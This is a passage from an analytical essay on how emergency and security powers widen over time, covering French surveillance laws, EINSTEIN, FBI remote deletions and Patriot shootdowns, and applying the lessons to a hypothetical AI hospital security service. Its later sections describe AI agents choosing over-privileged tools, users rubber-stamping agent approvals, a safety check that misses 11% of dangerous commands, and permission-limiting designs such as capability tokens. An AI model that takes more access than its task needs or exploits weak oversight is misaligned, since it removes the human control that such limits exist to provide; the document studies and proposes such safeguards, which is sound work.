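Parliament also set an end date of 31 December 2020 for these powers, then moved it to July 2021. In April 2021 the government proposed making them permanent. Its reasons, given in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à la prévention d'actes de terrorisme* (2021), were that the authorities had used the powers for three years and that the threat was still very high. Parliament agreed to the proposal that summer.

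This largely matches the ratchet Higgs describes. The powers shrank considerably, since the police now need a judge's approval to enter a home, but they remained broader than in October 2015. Parliament went from a 12-day emergency to a permanent law in less than six years.

### Why the Coronavirus Act expired

The British parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, within a week of receiving the bill. The act let officials detain people who might be infectious, let ministers ban gatherings, and relaxed councils' duties towards people who needed care. Most of its temporary powers had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. Members voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022.

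France also set end dates but kept replacing them with later ones, so an end date alone can't explain the difference. The threats were also different. Vaccination had visibly reduced the danger from the virus by early 2022, while no French minister could name a day when terrorism was over. Pandemic restrictions also affected nearly every voter, while house arrest in France affected a few hundred people with little political influence.

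The British government also had little use for several of the powers. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first year's prosecutions under the act, it found that every charge was wrong. The French police and intelligence services had used their powers constantly and had an organisation built around them, so they stood to lose more if the powers ended. In Britain, the provisions that lasted were the ones people had come to rely on. Courts had got used to hearings by video link, ministers extended those provisions by six months, and parliament made them permanent in 2022.

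The expiry of Britain's Coronavirus Act is less encouraging than it looks, because the government imposed England's lockdowns mostly under a permanent public health act from 1984, which is still in force. The government could let the Coronavirus Act expire partly because it kept this stronger tool. With only two countries to compare, nobody can say how much each of these differences mattered, but they are all consistent with the guess that an emergency power is most likely to last when its threat has no visible end, it burdens few people and somebody uses it every day. The hospital service meets all three conditions.

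### Cameras for the Paris Olympics

In May 2023, fourteen months before the Paris Games, France authorised a trial of algorithmic video surveillance. Software analyses the pictures from security cameras or drones and alerts a human operator when it detects something on a fixed list. A decree of August 2023 set out eight such events:

- an abandoned object;
- a weapon;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
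- somebody in a closed or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd movement;
- too many people in one place;
- a fire.

The law forbade facial recognition, any use of biometric data and any automatic link to police files. It covered sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, and the transport serving them. It was due to end on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Paralympics closed.

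Critics doubted the word "experiment" from the beginning. In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023* (2023), the Green member Sandra Regol said she would put the word in several sets of quotation marks. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called the trial a pseudo-experiment. In its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the trial with reservations, one of which required prefects to end an authorisation immediately once the conditions that justified it no longer applied.

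Police and transport companies used the software at the Games and many other events, including Taylor Swift's concerts in Paris. An official committee under Christian Vigouroux, a former senior judge, reported in January 2025 that the software did fairly well at spotting people in closed areas. It did badly at detecting weapons, fires and falls, and often mistook ordinary objects for abandoned luggage. On the national railway, 62% of the 270 alerts about abandoned objects were false, and staff judged only 21 relevant. Results for crowd movements were still uncertain, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). Stéphane Peu, who reported to the National Assembly on security at the Games, cited only one case in which the tool had proved useful, involving a lost mushroom picker.

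Parliament nevertheless voted three times to extend the trial. It first added an extension to a bill on transport safety. The constitutional court struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even indirect, to the original bill, as the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later case. The court didn't rule on whether the surveillance was acceptable. The original authorisation had already run out, so the trial had no legal basis for at least half a year.

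A bill to organise the 2030 Winter Games in the Alps then revived the trial until the end of 2027. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's law committee argued that the first trial had been too short to assess the technology. He also said that an experiment should not go on forever, and he approved of the extension ending before the Games.

Within months the government proposed continuing the trial to the end of 2030 and opening it to new places, as part of its 2026 bill on everyday crime, known as RIPOST. The Senate agreed in May, although the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie complained that the software didn't work for crowd movements or weapons and was uneven with abandoned objects, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. Interior minister Laurent Nuñez called the software indispensable and said it merely helped operators who face many screens. In June the lower house's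 law committee deleted the extension by adopting the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL318* (2026), whose sponsors argued that evaluations had shown the tool to be ineffective.

The government put it back in July. It argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) that a wider trial would test the technology more often and in more varied settings, providing more evidence before the final evaluation. The amendment attributed the idea to a Senate inquiry that de la Gontrie herself had co-led. Green and Socialist members unsuccessfully proposed keeping the 2027 date. Parliament passed the bill on 21 July, according to RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026).

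| | Law of May 2023 | Law of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Places | Risky sporting, recreational and cultural events, and transport serving them | Also buildings and public places at particular risk, from a list the interior minister sets |
| Longest single authorisation | One month, renewable | Three months, renewable, at the listed places |
| What the software does | Alerts a human to set events | The same |
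| Facial recognition | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The constitutional court approved nearly all of the law on 14 August 2026, and the government published it five days later, according to Boursorama's *Loi Ripost* (2026). The government's amendment would have let the software run at permanently exposed sites for as long as their cameras were authorised, which can be five years. The court capped each authorisation there at three months, according to Clubic. To run the software at a large station until the end of 2030, a prefect would now have to sign about 17 times instead of once. Critics can object each time, although prefects may well come to treat the signature as routine. La Quadrature du Net expects the renewals to make the surveillance practically permanent (*Loi RIPOST adoptée*, 2026).

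Başhoruz (2026), in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, reported that the transport minister has named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and the airports as possible sites. Lawyers were still waiting for the official list in early October. Clubic reads the law as still excluding protest marches, and there were no reports of the software being used at the violent cost-of-living demonstrations of 17 October. After those demonstrations, Clubic asked whether the prefect's vandalised residence in Bordeaux could now qualify as a place exposed "due to exceptional circumstances".

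La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, describes all this as a strategy of small steps. That description fits the trial's duration, which was meant to be 22 months and will now be about 91. But after three years and several rounds of lawmaking, the software still isn't allowed to identify anyone or act without a human. Courts and legislators have also blocked some extensions. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État ruled against the city of Nice, which had wanted to run similar software at school entrances without a law that allowed it. A joint committee of both houses removed from the RIPOST bill a proposal to legalise such software in shops.

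Whether this is mandate creep depends on how one reads the word "experimental". Parliament debated every step in public and had the whole widened trial before it in July 2026, so it made a decision in the sense used here. But it has never decided whether France should have algorithmic surveillance permanently, because each vote concerned only a longer trial. The mixed result became a reason to test more widely, and a good result would also have been a reason to continue. To avoid this, legislators would have needed to specify in 2023 which results would end the trial, such as a share of false alerts above a set figure.

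### What makes a running service hard to switch off

Suppose the hospital service has now run for two years. In that time, the hospitals have cut the night shift that watches their networks from six people to two, rewritten their procedures around the service's alerts and stopped training new staff to find intruders by reading logs. If the operator switched the service off, the hospitals would be less safe than before they had it, at least until they hired and trained four more people. Anyone arguing for removal would have to justify that period of weaker security, even if the ransomware family had died out a year ago.

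The operator also bears a larger share of the cost of removing a service than of the cost of keeping it. Suppose the operator would have to spend $0.6m to help the hospitals through the change. In the earlier calculation, the service's extra permissions harmed other people by $0.3m a month, so removal would pay for itself in two months if everyone's costs were counted. An operator that bears 5% of the harm saves only $15,000 a month and would need 40 months to recover its $0.6m. The withdrawal rate therefore tends to fall as a service ages, and a permission that survives its first few months is likely to last much longer than a constant rate would suggest.

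This kind of dependence takes time and daily use to develop. In the French trial, the software mostly ran for short periods around events, and when it lost its legal basis in 2025, the cameras and their operators remained. In its written case for the 2026 extension, the government mentioned no harm from the interruption. At a railway station where the software ran every day, a manager might well plan staffing around it.

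A service's memory has a similar effect. Over two years the hospital service learns which machines run backups on Sundays, which clinics get busy in the flu season and which alerts were caused by technicians working late. It might raise two false alarms a day where a fresh copy would raise forty. The service's accuracy then depends on records that the operator promised to delete after 90 days, and deleting them looks like needless damage. Any narrower replacement would also be at a disadvantage, because it would start without those records and raise forty false alarms a day.

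Operators could reduce this drawback by keeping what the service learned in a form that reveals little about people. A table of normal traffic for each type of machine would preserve much of the benefit without storing a two-year record of one nurse's shifts. Someone has to design the service this way early, before staff get used to alerts that rely on the full history.

Finally, people read the absence of attacks as proof that the service works. Suppose that, while the gang is active, unprotected hospitals face a 5% chance of a serious attack each month, and a working service halves it. At the start of a year, three possibilities seem equally likely: the gang is active and the service works, the gang is active and the service is useless, or the gang has gone. The chance of a year without an attack is 74% in the first case, 54% in the second and 100% in the third. After such a year, the probabilities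 are as follows:

| Possibility | Before the quiet year | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Gang active, service works | 33% | 32% |
| Gang active, service useless | 33% | 24% |
| Gang gone | 33% | 44% |

Twelve months without an attack have done little to strengthen the case for the service, and have made it noticeably more likely that nobody needs it. The operator will probably still present the year as a success, and the hospitals have no obvious way to dispute that.

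If an attack gets through, that is evidence against the service, because a successful attack is twice as likely when the service is useless as when it works. But the operator is more likely to conclude that the service needed more data, as it did after the incident with the payroll clerk's password. The hospitals would learn more from staged attacks than from whether a real attack succeeds. If testers imitated the gang twenty times and the service caught eighteen of the attempts, the hospitals would know that it works against that method. They would still need the police, or someone else who follows the gang, to find out whether the gang is still attacking anyone.

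## How the right to act widens

The last few of the ten small changes to the hospital service let it name the machine to disconnect, and then disconnect it at night unless somebody objected. A service that only reads records can harm the people it watches. Once it can disconnect machines, it can also harm a patient whose records it has never seen, and do so within seconds.

### Seven steps

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. One of its middle levels gives a person a limited time to veto the computer's next action. Seven steps are enough for a protective service. The table applies them to a suspected infection at three in the morning, using invented delays.

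| Step | What the service does | Delay | Cost of a false alarm | Undoing the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Writes a line in a log | Hours, until someone reads it | Almost none | Nothing to undo |
| Alert | Wakes the duty officer | 30 minutes | Lost sleep, and less trust in the next alert | Nothing to undo |
| Recommend | Names the machine to disconnect | 15 minutes | The officer may follow bad advice | Reconnect the machine |
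| Act with approval | Disconnects it when the officer clicks "yes" | 5 minutes | The same, but more likely, because a click takes less thought | Reconnect the machine |
| Act unless stopped | Disconnects it after ten minutes of silence | 10 minutes | A ward loses a machine while the officer sleeps | Reconnect it, once somebody notices |
| Act alone | Disconnects it at once | Seconds | A ward loses a machine and nobody had a chance to object | Reconnect it, once somebody notices |
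| Act on other people's systems | Deletes the gang's software from a supplier's server | Seconds | Damage to a firm that never agreed to the service | Perhaps impossible, since the operator may not be able to inspect the server |

Not every step shortens the delay. A service that waits ten minutes for objections acts later than one whose duty officer approves within five. The two steps differ in what happens when nobody answers. If the officer is asleep, a service that needs approval leaves the machine connected, while one that acts unless stopped disconnects it.

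The kind of action matters as well as how independently the system acts. A technician can reconnect a machine in a minute, but nobody can restore a deleted file without a copy. A service that disconnects machines without approval may therefore be safer than one that needs approval to delete files. Even a disconnection is only partly reversible. If a heart monitor drops off the network for six minutes and the nurses miss an alarm, reconnecting it doesn't undo any harm to the patient.

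Whether the hospital service should act alone depends heavily on how likely an attack is. Suppose the service raises 60 false alarms a month, a wrong disconnection costs $2,000 on average, and a careful duty officer would reject 90% of the false alarms. Suppose also that waiting five minutes for approval during a real attack lets the ransomware do another $1m of damage. If the service acts alone, it makes 54 more wrong disconnections a month, at a cost of $108,000. In a quiet month with a 2% chance of attack, acting immediately prevents an expected $20,000 of damage, so the hospitals lose $88,000. In an emergency with a 50% chance, it prevents an expected $500,000 and they gain $392,000. The two options break even at a chance of about 11%, so an operator that rightly let the service act alone during the emergency should require approval again once the risk falls below that level.

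### EINSTEIN, from recording to blocking

The US government's EINSTEIN system took about ten years to go from observing to acting on its own. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2003 to help protect civilian agencies' networks. The first version recorded who connected to whom, when and by what protocol, but not what they sent. CISA, the agency within the department that now runs the system, compares this in *EINSTEIN* to a camera at a building's entrance that records the cars going in and out.

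In January 2008 President George W. Bush ordered a wider programme to protect federal networks against intrusion. EINSTEIN 2, which CISA dates to 2008, raises an alert when traffic matches a signature, a pattern found in known attacks. It generates about 30,000 alerts on a typical day, and CISA says its staff evaluate each one. At a minute per alert, that would take 500 hours of work a day, or more than sixty people on eight-hour shifts, which makes automatic blocking appealing.

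EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated began blocking traffic in 2013. The department had planned to install its own equipment at internet providers, but in May 2012 it decided this would cost too much. Instead, it gave the providers classified threat information, and they did the blocking under its direction. At first they could block malicious emails and stop agencies' computers from looking up the addresses of known malicious sites.

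*Information Security* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, found that the system could recognise only attacks for which it had a signature. Its signatures at least partly covered 29 of the 489 flaws the auditors checked in five common programs, including Adobe Acrobat and Java. Only five of the 23 agencies required to use the detection stage were receiving the blocking service. The department had spent more than $1.2 billion on the system by the end of the 2014 fiscal year, but none of its performance measures showed how accurate the detection or blocking was. Officials replied that they had never meant the system to catch everything. They said it was aimed mainly at attackers backed by foreign states, and that agencies had their own tools for ordinary flaws.

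In the summer of 2015 the Office of Personnel Management reported that intruders had compromised the background investigation files of 21.5 million people. In November GAO issued a restricted version of its audit, which had found that nobody could say how well the system worked. On 18 December Congress nevertheless passed a law requiring civilian agencies to send all their outside traffic through the system. Like the theft at the hospital, the breach had made a wider permission look urgent.

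Three years later, GAO's *Information Security* (2018) reported that officials at 13 of the 23 agencies said some of their traffic still bypassed the sensors. One agency put the share at 20%. The system couldn't scan encrypted traffic, and the department still had no measure of how well it worked. By then all 23 agencies had address-lookup blocking, and 15 had fully implemented the email filter.

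EINSTEIN's right to act later narrowed. In late 2023 CISA told agencies that it would switch off the system's blocking of both email and address lookups on 22 December. According to Federal News Network, the agency had concluded that its classified information gave the email filter no appreciable advantage over commercial products. For address lookups, nearly all agencies had already moved to a new service, which CISA's *Protective Domain Name System Resolver* describes as the successor to EINSTEIN's blocking. The government therefore kept the right to block lookups but exercised it through a different system, so an audit of EINSTEIN alone would have shown only a reduction in permissions.

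This history mostly isn't mandate creep. Each stage had a name and a purpose, and in 2015 Congress decided on the whole system. But the department began blocking traffic before it could measure the accuracy of its alerts. Without a count of its false alarms, an operator can't do the calculation above, so it doesn't know whether acting alone helps.

### Acting on other people's machines

In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left web shells, small scripts that let an outsider control a server remotely, on thousands of servers. Microsoft announced the flaws on 2 March and released patches and detection tools, but hundreds of American servers still had web shells at the end of the month. On 13 April the FBI began removing those that one hacking group had installed. According to the Justice Department (2021), it sent a command through each web shell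 that made the server delete that shell.

The operation needed Justice Department approval and a warrant from a federal court in Houston, which allowed it to run until 23 April, according to NetSec.News' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* (2021). The FBI did not notify owners in advance. It tried to email them afterwards or asked their internet providers to pass on the message. In the warrant application, which Dark Reading's *FBI Operation Remotely Removes Web Shells From Exchange Servers* quotes, an agent justified the operation by saying that most victims were unlikely to remove the shells themselves because they either couldn't find the files or lacked the skill to delete them.

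The FBI limited its action to copying each shell and then deleting it. It didn't patch the servers or look for other malicious software. This reduced the possible damage, but an owner who never read the email might still have an intruder on the server.

The FBI has since repeated the method with different targets, each time with court authorisation. A federal rule that took effect in December 2016 allows one judge to approve remote searches of hacked computers in many districts at once.

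| Announced | Target | What the FBI did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Firewalls that Russian military hackers used to control other infected devices | Removed the malicious software and closed the ports the hackers had used |
| August 2023 | More than 700,000 computers infected with Qakbot, over 200,000 of them in the United States | Redirected them to its own servers, which told them to download an uninstaller |
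| January 2024 | Hundreds of old routers that Chinese state hackers had taken over | Deleted the malicious software and blocked it from reconnecting, until the owner restarted the router |
| February 2024 | Hundreds of routers used by Russian military intelligence | Deleted files, changed firewall rules and temporarily collected routing information |
| January 2025 | About 4,200 computers infected with PlugX, spying software linked to China | Made the software delete itself |

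In 2021 the FBI deleted one file from each server and changed nothing else. By early 2024 it was also changing settings on people's routers and briefly recording where their traffic went. Judges approved the operations one at a time, and none had to decide whether the FBI should generally be allowed to repair private equipment. The operations come close to mandate creep, although the one in 2025 went back to simple deletion. The FBI also announced the operations afterwards, which gives Congress a chance to object.

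The FBI acted because the servers' owners hadn't removed the web shells, and some of them probably never would have. Speed had little to do with it, since the web shells had been there for weeks and the FBI had time to seek a warrant. A hospital operator could make the same argument about a supplier that ignores warnings about its infected server, and it would be just as good. But the operator has no court to ask for permission, and acting without the supplier's consent would probably be a crime.

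Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law on 16 May 2025 (*New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*). The law gives the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, a standing power to break into and disable foreign servers that they identify as staging grounds for attacks, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*. To find these servers, the government may analyse data such as internet addresses from traffic that crosses Japan's borders, but not the content of messages or purely domestic traffic. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* expected the power to disable servers to be operational within a year and a half, and the use of communications data within two and a half years.

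Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions* reports that a new independent panel must approve both data collection and action against servers in advance, except in urgent cases. Dark Reading's account of the bill noted that the police's new "cyber harm prevention officers" could act without explicit approval when time was short. Attacks often unfold within hours, so the exception could cover a large share of cases unless the panel can respond at night.

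The FBI's warrants and the Japanese panel both leave out the machine's owner. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the foreign server that a Japanese officer disables may belong to a clinic or small business that doesn't know it was hijacked.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot system tracks objects in the air, classifies them and can launch missiles at them, with or without an operator's approval for each launch.

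On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because its criteria for that category were too broad. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board noted that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It said that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft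 as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a command post saw what seemed to be an incoming ballistic missile and ordered launchers to be made ready, but didn't order anyone to fire. One battery was in automatic mode, and it fired when its launchers became ready.

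The crew that shot down the Tornado had the right to refuse, but they had a minute to use it and their screen showed the aircraft as an incoming missile. In the second case, the officers seem to have believed that firing still needed an order, while the system's settings allowed it to fire without one. An operator that wants to know which step its service is on therefore has to check the settings as well as ask the staff.

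In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software, and recommended more involvement by the operators. The procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft. That is about one in 20,000 sorties, an error rate that would sound excellent for almost any other classifier, but with so few missiles it was also about one friendly aircraft for every four or five missiles engaged.

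The same arithmetic applies to the hospital service, because nearly all the machines it examines are healthy. It also gives some support to Anthropic's claim, in its dispute with the Defense Department, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A low error rate on tests is a poor guide to how many of a system's targets will be mistakes unless someone also estimates how many harmless objects it will meet.

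### Drift without a crisis

The right to act can also widen when nobody is under attack. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people use Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on a user's computer. At the time, it asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

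Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. The median turn was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced ones let the tool work and step in when something goes wrong. The company calls the rise in automatic approval a "steady accumulation of trust". It also notes that the longest turns grew steadily longer rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and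 December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The company cautions that some users may simply be changing a default they never liked, that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and that the longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January.

The 750-session users may have been different from the start. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. The rise may partly reflect heavy users' liking for automation rather than growing trust in it. The interruptions are also weaker evidence of supervision than they seem. In Anthropic's sample, users added missing context or corrections in about a third of them, while 17% happened because the tool was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 14% came from users who already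 had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Anthropic's later research, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the sceptic more support. It reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

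The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. Still, the decline during a session suggests that users don't keep watching closely. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier approval rate of 93% but finds that this doesn't simply mean nobody reviews anything. Users might still be checking the finished work.

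On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Instead of asking the user, the tool now sends each action to an automatic check, which blocks those it judges dangerous. In the experiment, the check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer runs, since it reports that teams using the new mode complete about 25% more code changes. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

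For users who had never changed a setting, the tool moved from acting with approval to acting unless another program stopped it. Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons. But the users who had granted the old permissions didn't make the decision, and many of them probably clicked past the notice.

These findings change the hospital calculation, which assumed that a careful duty officer rejects 90% of false alarms. If the officer catches only 13.6% of them, requiring approval prevents about eight wrong disconnections a month instead of 54 and saves only about $16,000. The speed of acting alone is worth $20,000 even in a quiet month, so the operator should now let the service act alone all the time. Reviewer fatigue can therefore be a good reason to remove the review, but the operator could also try to improve the review, for example by sending the officer fewer and better requests.

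### Tactical actions and strategic decisions

Drexler argued that competition pushes people to hand some decisions to AI much more than others. In tactical tasks such as missile guidance or financial trading, a slow decision is often worthless, so the faster system wins even if it sometimes behaves in unwanted ways. In strategic tasks such as military planning or business policy, the stakes are higher and a few hours' delay rarely matters. An AI system can propose several excellent plans for a person to choose from, so leaders gain little by giving up the choice, and most want to keep it.

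The Claude Code figures partly support him. Users reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to keep control of the plan but delegate the steps. Some of those rejections may only be requests for small changes, and a coding plan is very different from a national strategy, but the gap is large.

The need for speed explains less of the widening than Drexler's argument suggests. A ballistic missile leaves a crew almost no time, which is why Patriot had an automatic mode, but the crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have done better to wait. The FBI deleted the web shells because the servers' owners hadn't, and the Claude Code users were mostly saving themselves trouble. An operator may therefore hand over an action for convenience and say that speed required it.

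Many tactical permissions can also add up to a strategic one. Suppose the hospital service may disconnect any machine it suspects of running ransomware. One night, a supplier updates the radiology software at all forty hospitals, and the update rewrites thousands of files quickly, much as ransomware does. Within ten minutes, the service disconnects 6,000 of the 20,000 machines. It is allowed to make each disconnection, but together they close most of the region's emergency departments. The chief executives would have insisted on deciding for themselves whether to close them.

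The average of two false alarms a day doesn't show the risk of such a night, because it treats the errors as if they happened separately. Something similar happened in July 2024, though not through an AI agent's decision, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and some hospitals had to postpone procedures. EINSTEIN had the same structure in 2016, since its software applied the same detection rules at every sensor and couldn't tailor them to one agency.

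Choosing a setting can also be a strategic decision. If an engineer tells the service to disconnect a machine whenever the probability of infection is at least 30%, she accepts up to about seven wrong disconnections for every three right ones. She is deciding how much disruption patients should bear for the sake of security, though on her screen it looks like tuning. The stakes can be even higher across borders. If a Japanese officer disables a server that belongs to another state's military, that state may treat this tactical action as an attack by Japan.

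Drexler could reply that people still made the strategic choices here, because they wrote the rules and set the threshold. This is true, but his reassurance depends on leaders wanting to keep strategic decisions for themselves, and they can only keep a decision they recognise as strategic. The hospital executives agreed to let the AI disconnect a machine, but nobody asked them how many it could disconnect, and they never agreed to let it close their emergency departments.

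A limit on how many machines the service can disconnect would make it ask the people in charge before going further, unless they had already approved a plan for a larger shutdown. If the service had been required to stop and call someone after disconnecting 20 machines in an hour, the radiology update would have led it to disconnect less than one machine per hospital on average. But in a real outbreak the service would also reach the limit within minutes, and would then have to wait for an answer when delay does the most harm.

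## Limits built into the system

A rule that stops the hospital service after 20 disconnections in an hour protects the hospitals only while the limit stays at 20. The operator can probably raise it to 2,000 on the same screen where an engineer first set it. The value of a technical limit in an emergency therefore depends on what it forbids, who can lift it, and how long that takes.

### Who can lift a limit

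The table runs from the easiest limit to lift to the hardest. The times are rough guesses for the hospital service.

| Limit | In the hospital service | Who can lift it | What lifting it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the model | "Report only this ransomware family" | Anyone who can edit the instructions | A sentence, in minutes |
| An operator's setting | The service's account can't open login records | The operator's administrators | A changed setting, in about an hour |
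| A key that somebody else holds | Each hospital signs the permissions for its own login records | That hospital | Its agreement, in days or weeks |
| A capability or data store that doesn't exist | A detector trained on one ransomware family, or metadata that never leaves the hospital | Whoever can build the missing part | New engineering, over months |

An instruction is a weak limit partly because it works only if the model follows it. Models with a choice of tools often pick a more powerful one than the job needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of them did so more than 30% of the time. In the experiments of *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), telling models how much access each tool carries cut premature choices of over-powerful tools by half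 to two thirds among the larger ones. But with this information, most models mainly put off the choice until they had tried the standard tools. A protective service would reach that point in an attack that the standard tools couldn't stop.

An operator's setting is firmer than an instruction because software outside the model enforces it, and nothing the model writes can change it. The operator, however, can change either one. On the Friday evening after the theft of the patient records, the operator could have rewritten the instruction or given the model access to the login records.

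The third kind of limit requires the operator to ask someone else, while the fourth leaves nothing to ask for. For example, the health authorities behind the Apple and Google contact-tracing apps had no list of contacts to hand over. A limit can also be weaker than it appears. If a hospital's key is kept in an account that the operator administers, the key is only a setting the operator can change. Similarly, metadata that survives in a backup still exists, even if the deletion log shows it was deleted.

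### Least privilege

Least privilege, a principle that computer scientists formalised in 1975, means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. An engineer would start by splitting the hospital service into components. One reads network metadata and adds possible matches to a list. A second reads the list and can wake the duty officer, but has no access to traffic. Neither can open a patient file, and the copy that monitors hospital 12 can't read anything from hospital 13, so an intruder who takes over one component gains little.

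*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents need limits at several levels. The operator has to decide which tools the model can see, whether the current step requires the tool it picks, and what it may do with that tool, such as which machine it may disconnect. Further limits apply to how much data the tool returns and what the agent may pass to a helper.

Organisations rarely manage even simple limits on permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, a site for storing and building software, in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Surplus permissions survive because they are hardly ever used, so nobody notices and removes them. If a service has an unused permission to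 read login records and somebody urgently wants those records, its role can widen immediately because it already has access.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how far agents' permissions could be narrowed, using 600 office tasks at an invented company. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. Noyan counted the riskiest permissions three times and the least risky once. A fixed limit for each department removed 27.9% of this weighted exposure. Adding a small model that predicted the necessary permissions from each task's description raised the figure to 84.4%.

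That number slightly overstates how well the method works, because it includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. In the test, 21% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, well above the 10% limit that Noyan had set beforehand for real use. If a protective service can't do a fifth of its jobs, its staff will soon ask for wider settings.

Once the unused permissions are gone, widening the system's mandate requires adding a permission to a particular component. The operator's administrator can do that in about an hour. If each hospital's administrator controls access to that hospital's logs, forty administrators have to make the change.

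### Capability tokens

With ordinary access control, an account allowed to disconnect machines can disconnect any of them at any time. A capability token instead permits one named action, and the system carrying out that action checks the token each time. The token is practically impossible to forge because it carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

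Suppose the service detects ransomware on machine 114 at hospital 12:

1. The model proposes to disconnect the machine.
2. An issuer, a separate program that the model can't alter, compares the proposal with the rules.
3. If the rules allow it, the issuer signs a token for this service to disconnect machine 114 once, within the next 30 seconds.
4. A gateway at the hospital checks the signature, the time, the machine and whether anyone has used the token before, and then cuts the connection.

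In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system that uses tokens to limit what an agent can do. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes tokens that also carry a fingerprint of the exact action and the version of the rules that allowed it. A hijacked model can still propose something harmful but "cannot mint authority to execute it".

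Requiring a token for each action also makes actions easy to count. The faulty radiology update would have needed 6,000 tokens, and the issuer could have stopped issuing them at the twentieth.

How hard it is to widen the system's permissions depends on who holds the signing key. If the operator holds it, an engineer can change the issuer's rules in a few minutes, so the tokens protect against a misbehaving model but not against the operator. But someone else can hold the key, and the gateway can check signatures without contacting the issuer. If each of the forty hospitals holds the key for its own machines, the operator needs a hospital's agreement to widen the service there and forty agreements to widen it everywhere. Each hospital then needs either someone available to sign at any hour or an automatic issuer that follows the hospital's own rules.

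### Permissions that expire

Most permissions last until somebody revokes them, so they continue if neglected. An expiring permission instead ends on a set date unless somebody renews it.

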